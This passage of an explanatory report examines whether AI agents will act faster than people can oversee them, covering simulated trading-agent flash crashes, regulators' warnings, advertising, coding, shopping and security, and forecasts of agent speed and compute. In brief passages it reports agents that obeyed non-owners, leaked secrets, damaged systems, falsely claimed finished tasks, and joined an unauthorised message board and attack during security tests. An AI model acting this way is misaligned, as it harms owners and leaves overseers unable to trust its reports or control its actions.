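Supervisors can also fail to keep up with automated trading over a longer period. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million.

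### How three models react to bad news

Wang and Saxena wanted to know whether language-model agents could cause or worsen such a crash. They first ran each of three models on 108 market snapshots, three times per snapshot. In every snapshot the model owned 300 shares and could buy, sell or hold. Half of the snapshots included an unsourced report that US regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

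| Model | After the false headline | When only the price changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Sold in 77% of cases | Never traded |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Sold in 100% | Sold after large falls if it was already losing money |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Sold in 100% | Often bought after a fall, but sometimes sold if it was already losing money |

When a model sold, it almost always sold all 300 shares. The researchers also replayed real hoaxes, including a 2013 tweet from the hacked account of the Associated Press. DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold. Luna almost always held, usually because the report was unconfirmed. Gemini sold in only 28 percent of cases when the tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, compared with 96 percent when "the President" replaced his name. Gemini probably recognised the old hoax, which wouldn't help it with a new one.

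### The simulated market

The simulation covers an hour of trading in one stock worth $100 a share, in steps of one second. "Value traders" buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above, trading 80 shares a second for every dollar of difference. Each agent manages 300 shares and decides once every 240 seconds, the time Wang and Saxena measured for TradingAgents. The agents start their cycles at different moments, and each decision follows the probabilities from the snapshot tests.

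Ten minutes into the hour, one of three shocks hits the market:

- A false headline reaches nearly all agents. Without agents, the price falls 0.1 percent.
- A large trader sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes. Without agents, the price falls 2.6 percent.
- A larger trader sells 220,000 shares over five minutes, as a copy of the 2010 crash. Without agents, the price falls 9.2 percent.

The researchers count a fall of at least 5 percent below $100 as a flash crash. They ran each setting 50 times.

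After the false headline, 100 DeepSeek agents crashed the market in 2 percent of runs, 150 agents did so in 30 percent, and 200 agents did so in 92 percent. Groups of 300 or more crashed it in every run. The crash rates for Luna and Gemini agents were within eight percentage points of these.

The models differed much more after the 120,000-share sale, which involved no false news. The 2.6 percent fall became a flash crash in 32 percent of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents and in 94 percent with 300. It took more Gemini agents to cause flash crashes, which occurred in 58 percent of runs with 600 agents and 92 percent with 800. Luna agents didn't worsen the fall. In the copy of the 2010 crash, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall from 9.2 to 17.3 percent.

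### Why slow agents can crash a price

The price settles roughly where the value traders buy as many shares as others sell:

> fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second ÷ 80

The large trader sells 120,000 shares in 600 seconds, or 200 a second, and the price falls $2.50, close to the 2.6 percent fall in the simulation. Four hundred agents together also hold 120,000 shares, but if they all sell within one 240-second cycle, they sell 500 a second and the price falls $6.25. The price falls further for the same number of shares because the agents sell faster than buyers can absorb.

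In the simulation, 400 agents pushed the price down even further, by 9.6 percent, after the headline. The formula assumes a smooth flow of orders, but the agents sell in uneven blocks of 300, and each share they sell can lower the price by up to five times as much when the market is volatile. When the researchers switched off that volatility effect, 200 agents never crashed the market after the headline, but 400 always did.

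After the large sale, DeepSeek agents add a feedback loop. Falling prices put them at a loss, so they sell, which lowers the price further for the agents that decide next. Faster agents would make this worse. When DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240, the price drop in the simulated 2010 crash reached 35.9 percent.

None of these agents crosses the reaction threshold, because each takes four minutes to decide. In one run with 400 agents, the price stayed at $100 for four minutes after the headline, then fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes. A supervisor watching only the price would have seen nothing wrong until the orders arrived.

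### What changed when limits sat outside the model

Wang and Saxena then added three controls that don't depend on the language model's judgement. The "fast path" freezes new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall. The "hard limits" cap each agent at 300 shares and stop it from trading after a 3 percent loss. The source check blocks any reaction to a headline until a second source confirms it. The table gives the average deepest fall, in percent, with 400 DeepSeek agents.

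| Controls | False headline | Large sale | Copy of 2010 crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Agents without controls | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Fast path only | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Hard limits only | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Source check only | 0.1 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| All three | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |

The fast path works because a simple rule can react within a second, while the agents are still deciding. But the rule can also halt trading when nothing is wrong. In a calm hour, it halted trading an average of 0.6 times with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with Gemini agents.

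Fast rules aren't necessarily safe. Many investors use a stop-loss, which automatically sells a share once its price falls by a set amount. When the researchers replaced the halt at a 3 percent loss with a stop-loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each wave of sales triggered the next. The pause that US exchanges already apply to individual shares never began in the 300 runs with a false headline, because its reference price fell along with the market.

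### How well would this carry over to a real market?

The result depends heavily on the simulated buyers, the value traders, who know the share's true worth, never run out of money and never panic. Real buyers may do worse, or there may be more of them. With twice as much buying, 200 agents no longer crashed the market after the headline, though 400 still did. The simulation also leaves out high-frequency traders, who might buy during a fall or withdraw from the market.

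How much of the market the agents make up also matters. The simulated stock is thinly traded, and selling about $12 million of it over ten minutes moves the price 2.6 percent. In a market five times as deep, it took about 1,500 agents to cause a crash. The researchers point out that this is about 1 percent of Robinhood's agentic accounts. But each account holder would need to own $30,000 of the same stock and have an agent that sells everything at once, which seems unlikely for a little-known company. It is more plausible for a stock popular with small investors.

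Using identical models mattered less than expected for the headline crash. A mixture of all three models crashed the market in 92 percent of runs with 200 agents, because all three sell on such news. Varying the agents' decision cycles between 60 and 600 seconds helped more. With that variation, 400 agents crashed the market in 13 percent of runs, but 600 agents still did so in 97 percent. Splitting each sale into four smaller orders prevented all crashes with 200 agents, but none with 400.

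The rates for the large sale are less certain than they look, because each model's behaviour in each market state is based on only nine answers. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, the crash rate ranged from 40 to 100 percent for 300 DeepSeek agents and from 0 to 100 percent for 800 Gemini agents. The headline result is firmer, because 200 agents crashed the market in 9 of 10 runs when Luna made the decisions live, with prices that its own agents had already moved.

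The simulation therefore gives good reason to think that many agents selling their whole positions on the same news could crash the price of a thinly traded share, but it doesn't show how likely that is in practice.

### When model traders steady prices

Language-model traders can also make a market more stable. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulates a share whose true value jumps from $100 to $120 and later drops to $90. Traders that all use the same language model trade alongside "noise traders", who buy and sell at random. Each language-model trader receives an imperfect estimate of the true value.

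The more language-model traders took part, the closer the price stayed to the true value. When they made up the whole market, the average gap was $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini had the smallest gap because it placed the largest orders when it detected a wrong price.

The researchers then gave every agent the same eight pieces of commentary each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high. The average gap now grew as more language models took part, and at full participation it was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. Only 42 percent of Sonnet's orders moved the price in the right direction, whereas all three models got the direction right every time with neutral commentary.

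More agents can't average out an error that they share. Ross and colleagues describe this with a standard formula for the variance of an average:

> variance of the average error = (1 − *ρ*) × *σ*² ÷ *N* + *ρ* × *σ*²

Here *σ*² is the variance of one agent's error, *ρ* is the average correlation between agents' errors, and *N* is the number of agents. The first part shrinks as *N* grows, but the second doesn't. In a separate test of seven models, the variance of one model's error was 0.021, and the part that doesn't shrink was 0.010. By this formula, the variance would be 0.011 with ten agents and still 0.010 with a thousand. If the errors were independent, it would be 0.002 with ten agents.

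More capable models made more similar errors, and it didn't matter much whether the same company had developed them. This finding is the basis for the paper's claim that better models can create riskier systems. But the test compared 21 pairs from only seven models, so the pairs aren't independent. The market simulations ran each condition only three or five times. They also used one model family at a time, so they can't show how a mixture of families would behave.

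Both parts of the market result are probably exaggerated. Random traders are easy to beat, and the agents received an estimate of the true value that real traders would have to work out. The false commentary was also extreme, since it was unanimous, reached every agent in every round and told them to trade on the lower value. The simulation supports the concern about herding, but it provides no evidence about speed because it measures time in rounds, not seconds.

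Other work suggests that language models may herd less than older trading algorithms. Anand and colleagues simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw from a fund. Programs that learned by trial and error all withdrew, even when the fund was sound. Language models never withdrew from a sound fund, but their choices were hard to predict when the fund was in middling condition.

### What regulators have said

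In October 2025, Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets yet, according to Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In April 2026, the committee still judged that finance had not adopted AI agents in a way that posed a systemic risk, but it expected the risk to grow, possibly quickly.

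The warnings became more specific later that year. In June, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that agents could amplify volatility if they all responded to the same triggers in the same way. The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reported that the Bank was studying market-wide kill switches with other central banks, and that she thought investors still used AI mainly for research. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reported that she also said it was probably unrealistic for a person to approve every agent action. By November, Hall was warning that trading agents could collude and make it harder to find buyers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

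In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent 13 questions about herding by AI trading agents to the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets. On 16 November, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr raised the same concern about traders who rely on a small group of models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). A Federal Reserve report had just found that 87 percent of the contacts it surveyed saw AI as a risk to the financial system. That figure is weak evidence of concern about trading agents, because the worries included cyberattacks and falling profits at AI companies.

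Most of these statements describe what could happen. The FCA plans to make firms report serious AI failures and near-misses, which could eventually provide evidence about actual incidents.

Barr also warned that agents acting for ordinary bank customers could speed up a bank run, as CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reported. Even if each agent took a full minute to move its owner's savings, thousands of them acting on the same rumour could cause trouble.

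## Which other domains are likely to come early?

Outside finance, online advertising is the leading candidate because its auctions already close in about a tenth of a second, though ordinary software places the bids and language-model agents work only on the slower deals around the auctions. In software development, agents already write more than people can read. Shopping agents have the clearest reason to become faster, because in a large simulation the first seller to make an offer usually won the customer.

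### Five criteria

Five features of a domain make fast interaction between agents easier, or give owners a reason to allow it:

- Its actions are already machine-readable, so an agent can send an order or a command without clicking through a website.
- Being first pays, so owners gain from faster models, shorter reasoning and fewer approvals.
- Errors are cheap or reversible, so owners risk little by letting agents act alone.
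- The law doesn't require a person to approve each action.
- Many agents with different owners take part. This doesn't speed up any agent, but it means that agents respond to strangers' agents and that no single owner can stop them all.

Share trading meets four of the five conditions. It fails the one about errors, as Knight Capital's losses show, but firms automated it anyway. A large reward for speed can evidently outweigh expensive mistakes. Where the reward is smaller, owners will probably let agents act alone first where they can do little damage.

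| Domain | Machine-readable actions | Reward for being first | Cheap or reversible errors | No legal need for approval | Many owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising auctions | Yes | Only for meeting the deadline | Yes, for a single advert | Yes, apart from privacy rules | Yes |
| Software development and operations | Yes | Usually weak | Code yes, live systems often not | Mostly | Rarely |
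| Shopping and negotiation | Increasingly | Strong in a simulation | Mostly, for small purchases | Mostly | Potentially |
| Agent social sites | Yes | Weak | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Computer security | Yes | Strong | Sometimes | Mostly | Yes |

### Advertising

When somebody opens a web page with space for an advert, an exchange sends a description of the space to companies that bid on behalf of advertisers. Each company's program replies with a price or an empty bid, and the winning advert appears. Google puts the whole process at around 100 milliseconds. Bidders have a deadline, and replying earlier gives no advantage. Google's *Testing and Releasing Your Application* sets the deadline at 80 to 1,000 milliseconds, depending on the format and the type of auction, and allows at most 2 percent of a bidder's replies to arrive late.

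The leading language models can't bid this way, because even their first token usually takes about a second or more. Calling several outside services during the auction is also too slow. According to *Is the future agentic?* by IAB UK, the British trade body for digital advertising, the combined delay exceeds the 200 to 500 milliseconds available for a bid.

The IAB Tech Lab, which writes the industry's technical standards, responded by moving the outside programs into the auction. Its Agentic Real Time Framework became final in August 2026. According to the trade publication PPC Land, it works as follows:

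1. A vendor packs its program, such as a fraud check or a pricing formula, into a container, which is a sealed package of software.
2. The exchange or another host runs the container in its own data centre and normally blocks its other network connections.
3. During an auction, the host sends the program selected details of the advertising space and a time limit in milliseconds.
4. The program proposes changes, such as a higher minimum price, and the host accepts or rejects each one.

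In April 2026 the company Bedrock Platform began running its whole bidding program inside Index Exchange. Index Exchange says each run takes under five milliseconds. The IAB Tech Lab says its framework cuts delay by 90 percent, but this is its own figure.

The programs in the auction are called agents, but they are closer to delegated code than to language models, though a language-model agent might write or configure them beforehand. In January 2026 the IAB Tech Lab published a roadmap for adding agent protocols such as MCP and A2A to its existing standards. NewscastStudio's *IAB Tech Lab releases roadmap to scale agentic advertising* (2026) described the aim as "low-latency, machine-speed execution". But the standard's example program requests only half a processor core and 256 megabytes of memory. A language model with 8 billion parameters would need about 30 times as much memory, even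 at one byte per parameter. In five milliseconds, a small model on a GPU writes only two or three tokens.

Language-model agents have a more natural role in planning advertising campaigns and agreeing deals between buyers and sellers. PPC Land reports that the firm DataBeat measured AI agents buying more like television buyers, with 86 percent fewer auctions. The Desk (2026) reports that in version 2.3 of the IAB Tech Lab's agent protocols, every step that commits money follows fixed rules, and a person must approve spending outside set limits. Few agents take part so far. According to PPC Land, the IAB Tech Lab's registry, where companies can look for agents to work with, reached ten entries when Amazon joined.

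A single error in an advertising auction costs little, since an advert costs half a cent at $5 per thousand views. A faulty program that wrongly bought 1,000 adverts a second would spend $5 a second, or $3,000 if people took ten minutes to stop it. A fixed budget could end the loss sooner. Detecting the errors could be harder than limiting the loss, because neither the buyer nor the seller normally inspects a sealed container, the host doesn't have to report which changes it rejected, and the standard includes no check that a bid request still makes sense after the changes.

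### Software development and operations

Code, commands, test results and logs are all text, so software work suits language models unusually well. It is also the main area where Reid and colleagues found organisations running several agents together.

These agents exchange messages slowly, but they produce text faster than their owners can read it. In the developers' sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, a typical step took 4.9 seconds and produced 214 tokens, or about 160 words. If tools take 60 percent of the working time, an agent produces roughly 800 words a minute, more than three times Brysbaert's average reading speed. Its owner would still be unable to keep up even if half of those words were hidden reasoning.

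Companies can read every code change, check samples or rely on automatic tests. *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try* (Witts, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Dave Aitel, who works at OpenAI, expected people to stop reviewing individual code changes within a year. He called such review a bottleneck and a waste of people's time, and compared it to checking the inside of a calculator.

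The comparison makes coding agents seem more reliable than they are. A calculator gives the same answer every time, and its maker can test it against known results, but an agent's new code may fail in a case that no test covers. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the forecast, since it sells coding agents. Still, the forecast is plausible for routine changes that good tests cover. Where it comes true, tests and gradual release will have to replace human review.

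Development and operations differ most in how easily people can undo mistakes. Developers keep earlier versions of their code, so they can usually reverse a bad change before it reaches customers. Operations means running the live systems, where an agent might expose a password, shut down a service or delete a database, which can't be recovered without a backup. Some operational work is still fairly safe to automate, such as the scheduler tuning in Ye and colleagues' test.

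In software, being first rarely matters, except during an outage or when a company has to fix a security flaw. Most agents that work together also have the same owner, although this doesn't guarantee that the owner controls them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's security tests shared an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The main pressure is therefore the amount of work, and owners can relieve it by running fewer agents or giving them narrower permissions.

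### Shopping and the first offer

If buyers and sellers both use agents, a seller's speed may decide who gets the sale. The best evidence comes from *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project that simulates a market of customers who want to order Mexican food or hire a contractor. The smaller version has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger one has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

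Suppose a customer wants crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches a directory, writes to some of the restaurants, and receives messages and offers from their agents. It then pays for one of the offers. At the start it doesn't know the prices or which restaurants have live music, and the restaurants don't know the customer's budget. Bansal and colleagues score each purchase as

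> benefit to the customer = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. Value is twice the average price of the items. If the flautas cost $10 on average, an order that meets every requirement and is priced at $9 is worth 20 − 9 = $11 to the customer. An order at the same price that lacks the required live music is worth 0 − 9 = −$9.

When given the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total benefit. When the directory returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit fell by 4.3 percent for GPT-4o, 44 percent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models wrote to only a small share of the businesses on the longer list.

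Timing had an even stronger effect. Customers' agents accepted the first offer they received in 60 to 100 percent of cases and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the business that replies first. In their mildest example the advantage was only 4.5-fold, as GPT-4.1 hired the contractor with the first offer 60 percent of the time and the one with the third offer 13.3 percent. The order of the search results made little difference to the leading models.

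Accepting the first offer hurts the customer only when a better one arrives later, and the results for longer lists suggest that this happens. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with more choice write to more unsuitable businesses and then accept an early, poor offer from one of them. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

A seller's agent only has to reply faster than its rivals to gain this advantage, even if it takes more than a second. Those rivals would then have a reason to buy faster service too, and reply times could keep falling even though no customer cares about a few seconds.

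Buyers can easily end this race to reply first. If a customer's agent collects offers for 30 seconds and then compares them all, a reply after one second has no advantage over a reply after 29. A marketplace could impose the same rule on everyone. Because owners can make their agents wait with one instruction, the reward for speed will probably not last as long in shopping as in share trading.

### Negotiation between people's agents

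In December 2025, Anthropic tested negotiation between agents with real goods (*Project Deal*, 2026). Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each employee received a budget of $100. Their agents then posted listings, made offers and haggled in the company's chat program for a week, without being able to consult their owners. The agents made 186 deals, together worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each, and the employees met afterwards to exchange the items.

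Speed gave no advantage in this market because the software called on the agents in random order. That rule made sense for Anthropic's test of how well agents represent people. It also shows that a marketplace can let agents bargain freely without rewarding the fastest.

People could have followed these agents easily. With two parties to each deal, the average participant had five or six deals to read about, and people had time to notice a mistake before the handover in person. Anthropic deliberately removed human approval, but says it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way in the real world. One employee's agent bought the same snowboard the employee already owned, which a single question to the employee would have prevented.

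Anthropic also ran the market with two models, Claude Opus 4.5, then its leading model, and Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. The people they traded for hardly noticed the difference; of the 28 who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku.

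These price differences matter for speed because smaller models usually reply faster. A seller using a small model might win more customers by replying first but earn less from each, without learning why. Neither experiment tested both effects together, so it is unclear which would be larger.

Shopping still falls short of the criteria in practice. Payment protocols let owners approve purchases in advance, and many small purchases can be returned. But both experiments used artificial markets, so they don't show that agents with different owners already trade with one another in ordinary shopping.

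### Agent social sites

Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents post and comment, does have many agents with different owners. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts 290,251 posts and 1.84 million comments by 8 February 2026, excluding posts that agents had repeated more than 1,000 times. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) counts 2.19 million posts and 11.25 million comments over 60 days.

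The longer count is about 156 messages a minute. Even at ten words each, reading them all would take more than six people working around the clock, so no one person can oversee the whole site by reading everything. The owner of a typical agent has very little to read, since the median agent posted three times in 60 days and more than a quarter posted only once. The busiest agent wrote 10,235 posts, or about one every eight minutes.

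Replies are quick but conversations are short:

| | *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), early activity | *Form Without Function* (2026), later and larger sample |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with at least one comment | 94.6% | 40.4% |
| Median time to the first comment | 24 seconds | 55 seconds |

In the early Moltbook sample, only 6.5 percent of comments received a reply and no thread went deeper than five levels, which makes the site a weak example of agents influencing one another. As the site grew, more than half of all posts received no comments.

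*Form Without Function* also found that the fastest tenth of first comments arrived within six seconds. It concludes that this is too little time for reading and writing, and that an automatic layer must be producing the comments. Six seconds is too short for a person, but a language model at ordinary output speeds can read a short post and write a sentence or two in about that time. Response times alone can't show whether a comment came from a simple script or from an agent that had processed the post.

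Agents can cause trouble in shared channels at any speed. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents in a live laboratory, and some of the researchers tried to make the agents fail. The agents had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, their own files, persistent memory and the ability to run commands. Across the eleven cases the paper describes, agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, revealed sensitive information, damaged systems, used resources without limit and passed unsafe habits to one another.

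In several cases the agents also reported that they had finished a task when they had not. An owner who trusts such a report will notice the problem later and so intervene later. Unlike a foolish post, which a site can delete, a password can't be taken back once an agent has revealed it. The researchers set out to find weaknesses, so the cases show that these failures can happen in realistic conditions, but not how often.

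### Computer security

In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders both gain from acting first, and in March 2026 Francis deSouza, the chief operating officer of Google Cloud, argued that people can no longer keep pace. IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026) quotes him calling human approval "just too slow when you have an agentic attack". According to Witts, he also said that the time between a first break-in and the attackers' spread to other machines had fallen from over ten minutes to under 30 seconds. Google sells automated defences, so it benefits if customers believe this. But PayPal's security chief said that his company already responds without a person when it is certain a threat is real. David Boda of the British building society Nationwide, however, wouldn't yet let an agent lead its defence, and Erez Yalon of the security firm Checkmarx thought many organisations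 weren't mature enough to remove people from the process.

Figures from a competitor suggest that 30 seconds describes the fastest attacks, not typical ones. CrowdStrike (2026) measured an average of 29 minutes from entry to spread in 2025, with a fastest case of 27 seconds. The 22-second median in Google's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) measures something else, the time until one criminal group hands its access to another. Kutscher also reports that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11, and doesn't consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. SecurityWeek reports that in Verizon's 2026 study, companies took a median of 43 days to fix known flaws fully, up from 32. None of these figures measures how long a person takes to approve a defensive step. A five-minute approval would be far too slow against an attack that spreads in 27 seconds, but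 it would matter little in a break-in that nobody notices for two weeks. Automatic responses therefore make most sense for clear threats and for steps that are easy to undo, such as briefly disconnecting a computer.

### How close is each domain?

In the table, "close" means agents could cross the threshold with existing models and modest changes to their permissions or surroundings, and "distant" means larger changes would have to come first. The ratings for advertising auctions describe ordinary programs, and those for computer security describe attacks in general, most of which don't yet depend on language-model agents.

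| Domain | Reaction | Reading | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising auctions | Crossed: Google gives around 100 milliseconds per auction | Crossed: at that speed, even one auction at a time makes 600 a minute | Crossed, but a single wrong advert costs about half a cent |
| Advertising deals between agents | Distant: agents have to check what is available and sometimes wait for a person | Distant: PPC Land counted ten entries in the registry | Distant: The Desk reports human approval outside set limits |
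| Software development and operations | Distant: Yuan and colleagues measured just under a minute per subagent call | Crossed: one agent can write roughly 800 words a minute | Close: owners can undo most code changes but not every action on a live system |
| Shopping and negotiation | Close: short messages take one to eight seconds, and Bansal and colleagues found a large advantage for the first offer | Distant: the 69 people in Anthropic's test had five or six deals each | Close: agents can already pay without asking, but many purchases are small or returnable |
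| Agent social sites | Close: the fastest tenth of first comments in *Form Without Function* took up to six seconds | Crossed for whoever oversees the site, at about 156 messages a minute; distant for most owners | Close: a site can delete posts, but not recall secrets like those that agents revealed in *Agents of Chaos* |
| Computer security | Distant: the fastest spread that CrowdStrike saw took 27 seconds | Close: security chiefs quoted by Witts say people can't review every action | Crossed in the fastest attacks; close in the average one, which takes 29 minutes to spread |

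## When could this become routine, and what could delay it?

Short messages without reasoning could routinely take less than a second by about 2029, if providers use better chips to generate text faster. Messages that follow even brief reasoning probably won't be that fast until the 2030s. People already can't read everything a busy coding agent writes. How soon agents will routinely do harm faster than people can stop it depends mostly on how many agents each person supervises and on what owners let the agents spend or delete. These dates are rough, because hardly anyone has published a forecast of how fast agents will interact.

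### Forecasts of speed and forecasts of capability

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a fictional company that in September 2027 runs 300,000 copies of its best model at about 50 times the speed of human thought. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagined millions of copies of a model working at 10 to 100 times human speed, though he added that slow software and the physical world might hold them back.

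Neither text defines human speed in tokens. If it is Brysbaert's average reading speed, 50 times human speed is about 265 tokens a second, which some services already exceed. The earlier exchange of 500 tokens would then take 2.4 seconds, so even the copies in *AI 2027* wouldn't cross the reaction threshold. But if all 300,000 copies wrote down everything they thought at that pace, it would take 15 million people (300,000 × 50) reading without a break to follow them.

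Most other forecasts concern capability, not speed. The chart by the evaluation organisation METR that Reid and colleagues reproduce measures software tasks by how long they take human professionals, so a model with a "four-hour" horizon might finish such a task in ten minutes or ten hours. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, which doesn't tell us how fast agents would interact. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives growth rates for capability, training and chips, but none for output speed. The *AI 2027* team has since turned to slowing AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, for example, wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, but this view concerns when systems become dangerous, not how fast each copy runs. Of all these sources, only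 *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay give a figure for running speed, and both assume it.

### When could an exchange take less than a second?

A leading model that writes 75 tokens a second at its standard price would take 7.2 seconds to complete an exchange without tools, assuming half a second to the first token, 400 reasoning tokens and 100 visible ones. Cutting that to one second with the same initial delay would require 1,000 tokens a second, about 13 times today's speed.

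The table shows when that change would happen under two growth scenarios. The faster scenario uses Epoch AI's finding that chip performance per dollar has risen 49 percent a year since 2023, and assumes that providers use the whole gain to increase speed. The slower scenario uses Erdil's estimate of 25 percent per chip generation and assumes a new generation every two years. Each row changes one input.

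| Input | Tokens a second needed | Fast growth | Slow growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,000 | 2033 | 2050 |
| No reasoning | 200 | 2029 | 2035 |
| 5,500 reasoning tokens instead of 400 | 11,200 | 2039 | 2071 |
| First token after 0.25 seconds | 667 | 2032 | 2046 |
| Owner already pays for 750 tokens a second | 1,000 | 2027 | 2029 |
| One quick lookup before replying | No speed is enough | Never | Never |

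If fixed waits are too long, faster output can never bring an exchange under one second. As calculated earlier, even one quick lookup is enough to prevent it, and so is a model that needs a full second to begin. Otherwise, reasoning length affects the date most. Under fast growth, longer reasoning delays the date by ten years, from 2029 to 2039, while paying for faster hardware brings it forward by six years and halving the first wait brings it forward by one.

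The standard service may cross the threshold even later than the slow column shows, because its speed barely changed in the past two years while chips improved. Providers apparently used the faster chips for better models, longer reasoning and lower prices. But an owner who wants quick replies can already switch reasoning off, so some exchanges will cross the threshold long before the typical one does.

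### When will agents write more than their overseers can read?

Model speed now hardly affects this threshold, which depends mainly on how many agents each person supervises and how much of the agents' text that person tries to read. A full-time reader manages 238 words a minute, and the last column assumes a person who reads for one hour of an eight-hour day.

| What the overseer reads | Words a minute per agent | Agents per full-time reader | Agents for one hour a day |
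|---|---|---|---|
| Everything a coding agent writes | 800 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| Three 100-word messages a minute | 300 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A ten-word log line each minute | 10 | 24 | 3 |
| A 300-word report each hour | 5 | 48 | 6 |

Agents have already crossed the threshold in the top two rows. For the other rows, suppose each overseer has one agent now and the number grows 3.4-fold a year, the rate at which Epoch AI estimates the world's capacity to run models is growing. Someone reading log lines full time would then fall behind in mid-2029, and someone reading them for an hour a day would fall behind in autumn 2027. With hourly reports instead of log lines, the full-time reader would fall behind in early 2030 and the hour-a-day reader in spring 2028.

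If the number of agents per person only doubled each year, a full-time reader of log lines could keep up until 2031, two years longer. What the overseer reads makes a bigger difference, because agents have already crossed the threshold for one kind of reading and might cross it for another in 2030. But an overseer who reads only reports depends on the agents, or on another program, to report truthfully.

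### When will harm come too fast to stop?

Here the answer depends on how much loss an owner can accept:

> loss before anyone stops the agents = agents × actions per minute × loss per action × minutes to stop them

Suppose the owner can accept a loss of $10,000, each agent takes three actions a minute, a wrong action costs $20, and people need ten minutes to notice a mistake, decide what to do and stop the agents. An agent that gets every action wrong loses $600 in that time, so 17 agents making the same mistake would exceed the owner's limit. With the growth assumed above, an owner who has one agent now would have 17 in spring 2029.

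Halving the response time doubles the number of agents needed to 34 and delays the date only to autumn 2029. If agents acted ten times as fast, or made payments ten times as large, two would be enough, and the date would be mid-2027. With a spending cap of $10,000 across all agents, there would be no such date. The inputs are invented, and a real owner's might differ tenfold, but a cap has this effect whatever the other numbers are.

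The formula leaves out harm to others. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, 200 agents crashed a share price even though each agent sold only its owner's shares. An owner counting only its own losses would have underestimated the damage.

### Could a shortage of chips slow agents down?

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimated how much text the world's newest Nvidia chips could generate if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model. For the end of 2025, the estimate was 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts, and 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. Long prompts reduce output this much because the chips must first process the whole prompt and then read the stored results for every token they generate.

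Epoch AI estimated that demand would be 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second if every programmer who uses AI daily used as much of it as staff at Meta, or as the heaviest permitted users at Apple. Capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year, while the available signs of demand, such as Google's token counts, grow about tenfold. At 25,000 tokens per prompt, demand would overtake supply in about five months if it started at the top of the estimated range, and in about three years if it started at the bottom.

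Computing capacity also limits how many agents can run. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues studied, a coding agent wrote an average of about 17.5 tokens per second of working time. At that rate, 500 million tokens a second would support just under 30 million agents working continuously, or about one for every software engineer in the world. The true number is probably higher, because Epoch AI's model assumes that each prompt is processed from scratch and leaves out chips that make up about 60 percent of supply.

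Epoch AI reported in November that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. If that continues, total capacity will eventually grow 2.5-fold a year too. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so one started now will open around the start of 2029.

A shortage would raise the price of tokens from large models, and Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has already cut customers' quotas at peak hours. Fast service would probably be affected most because it uses far more chips per token than ordinary service. Anthropic's fast mode already cost six times as much for 2.5 times the speed. Providers could also put more customers on each machine. In Epoch AI's simplified model, a rack of 72 GPUs reaches its maximum output at about 870 simultaneous users with short prompts and 130 with 25,000-token prompts, after which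 each additional user only slows the others.

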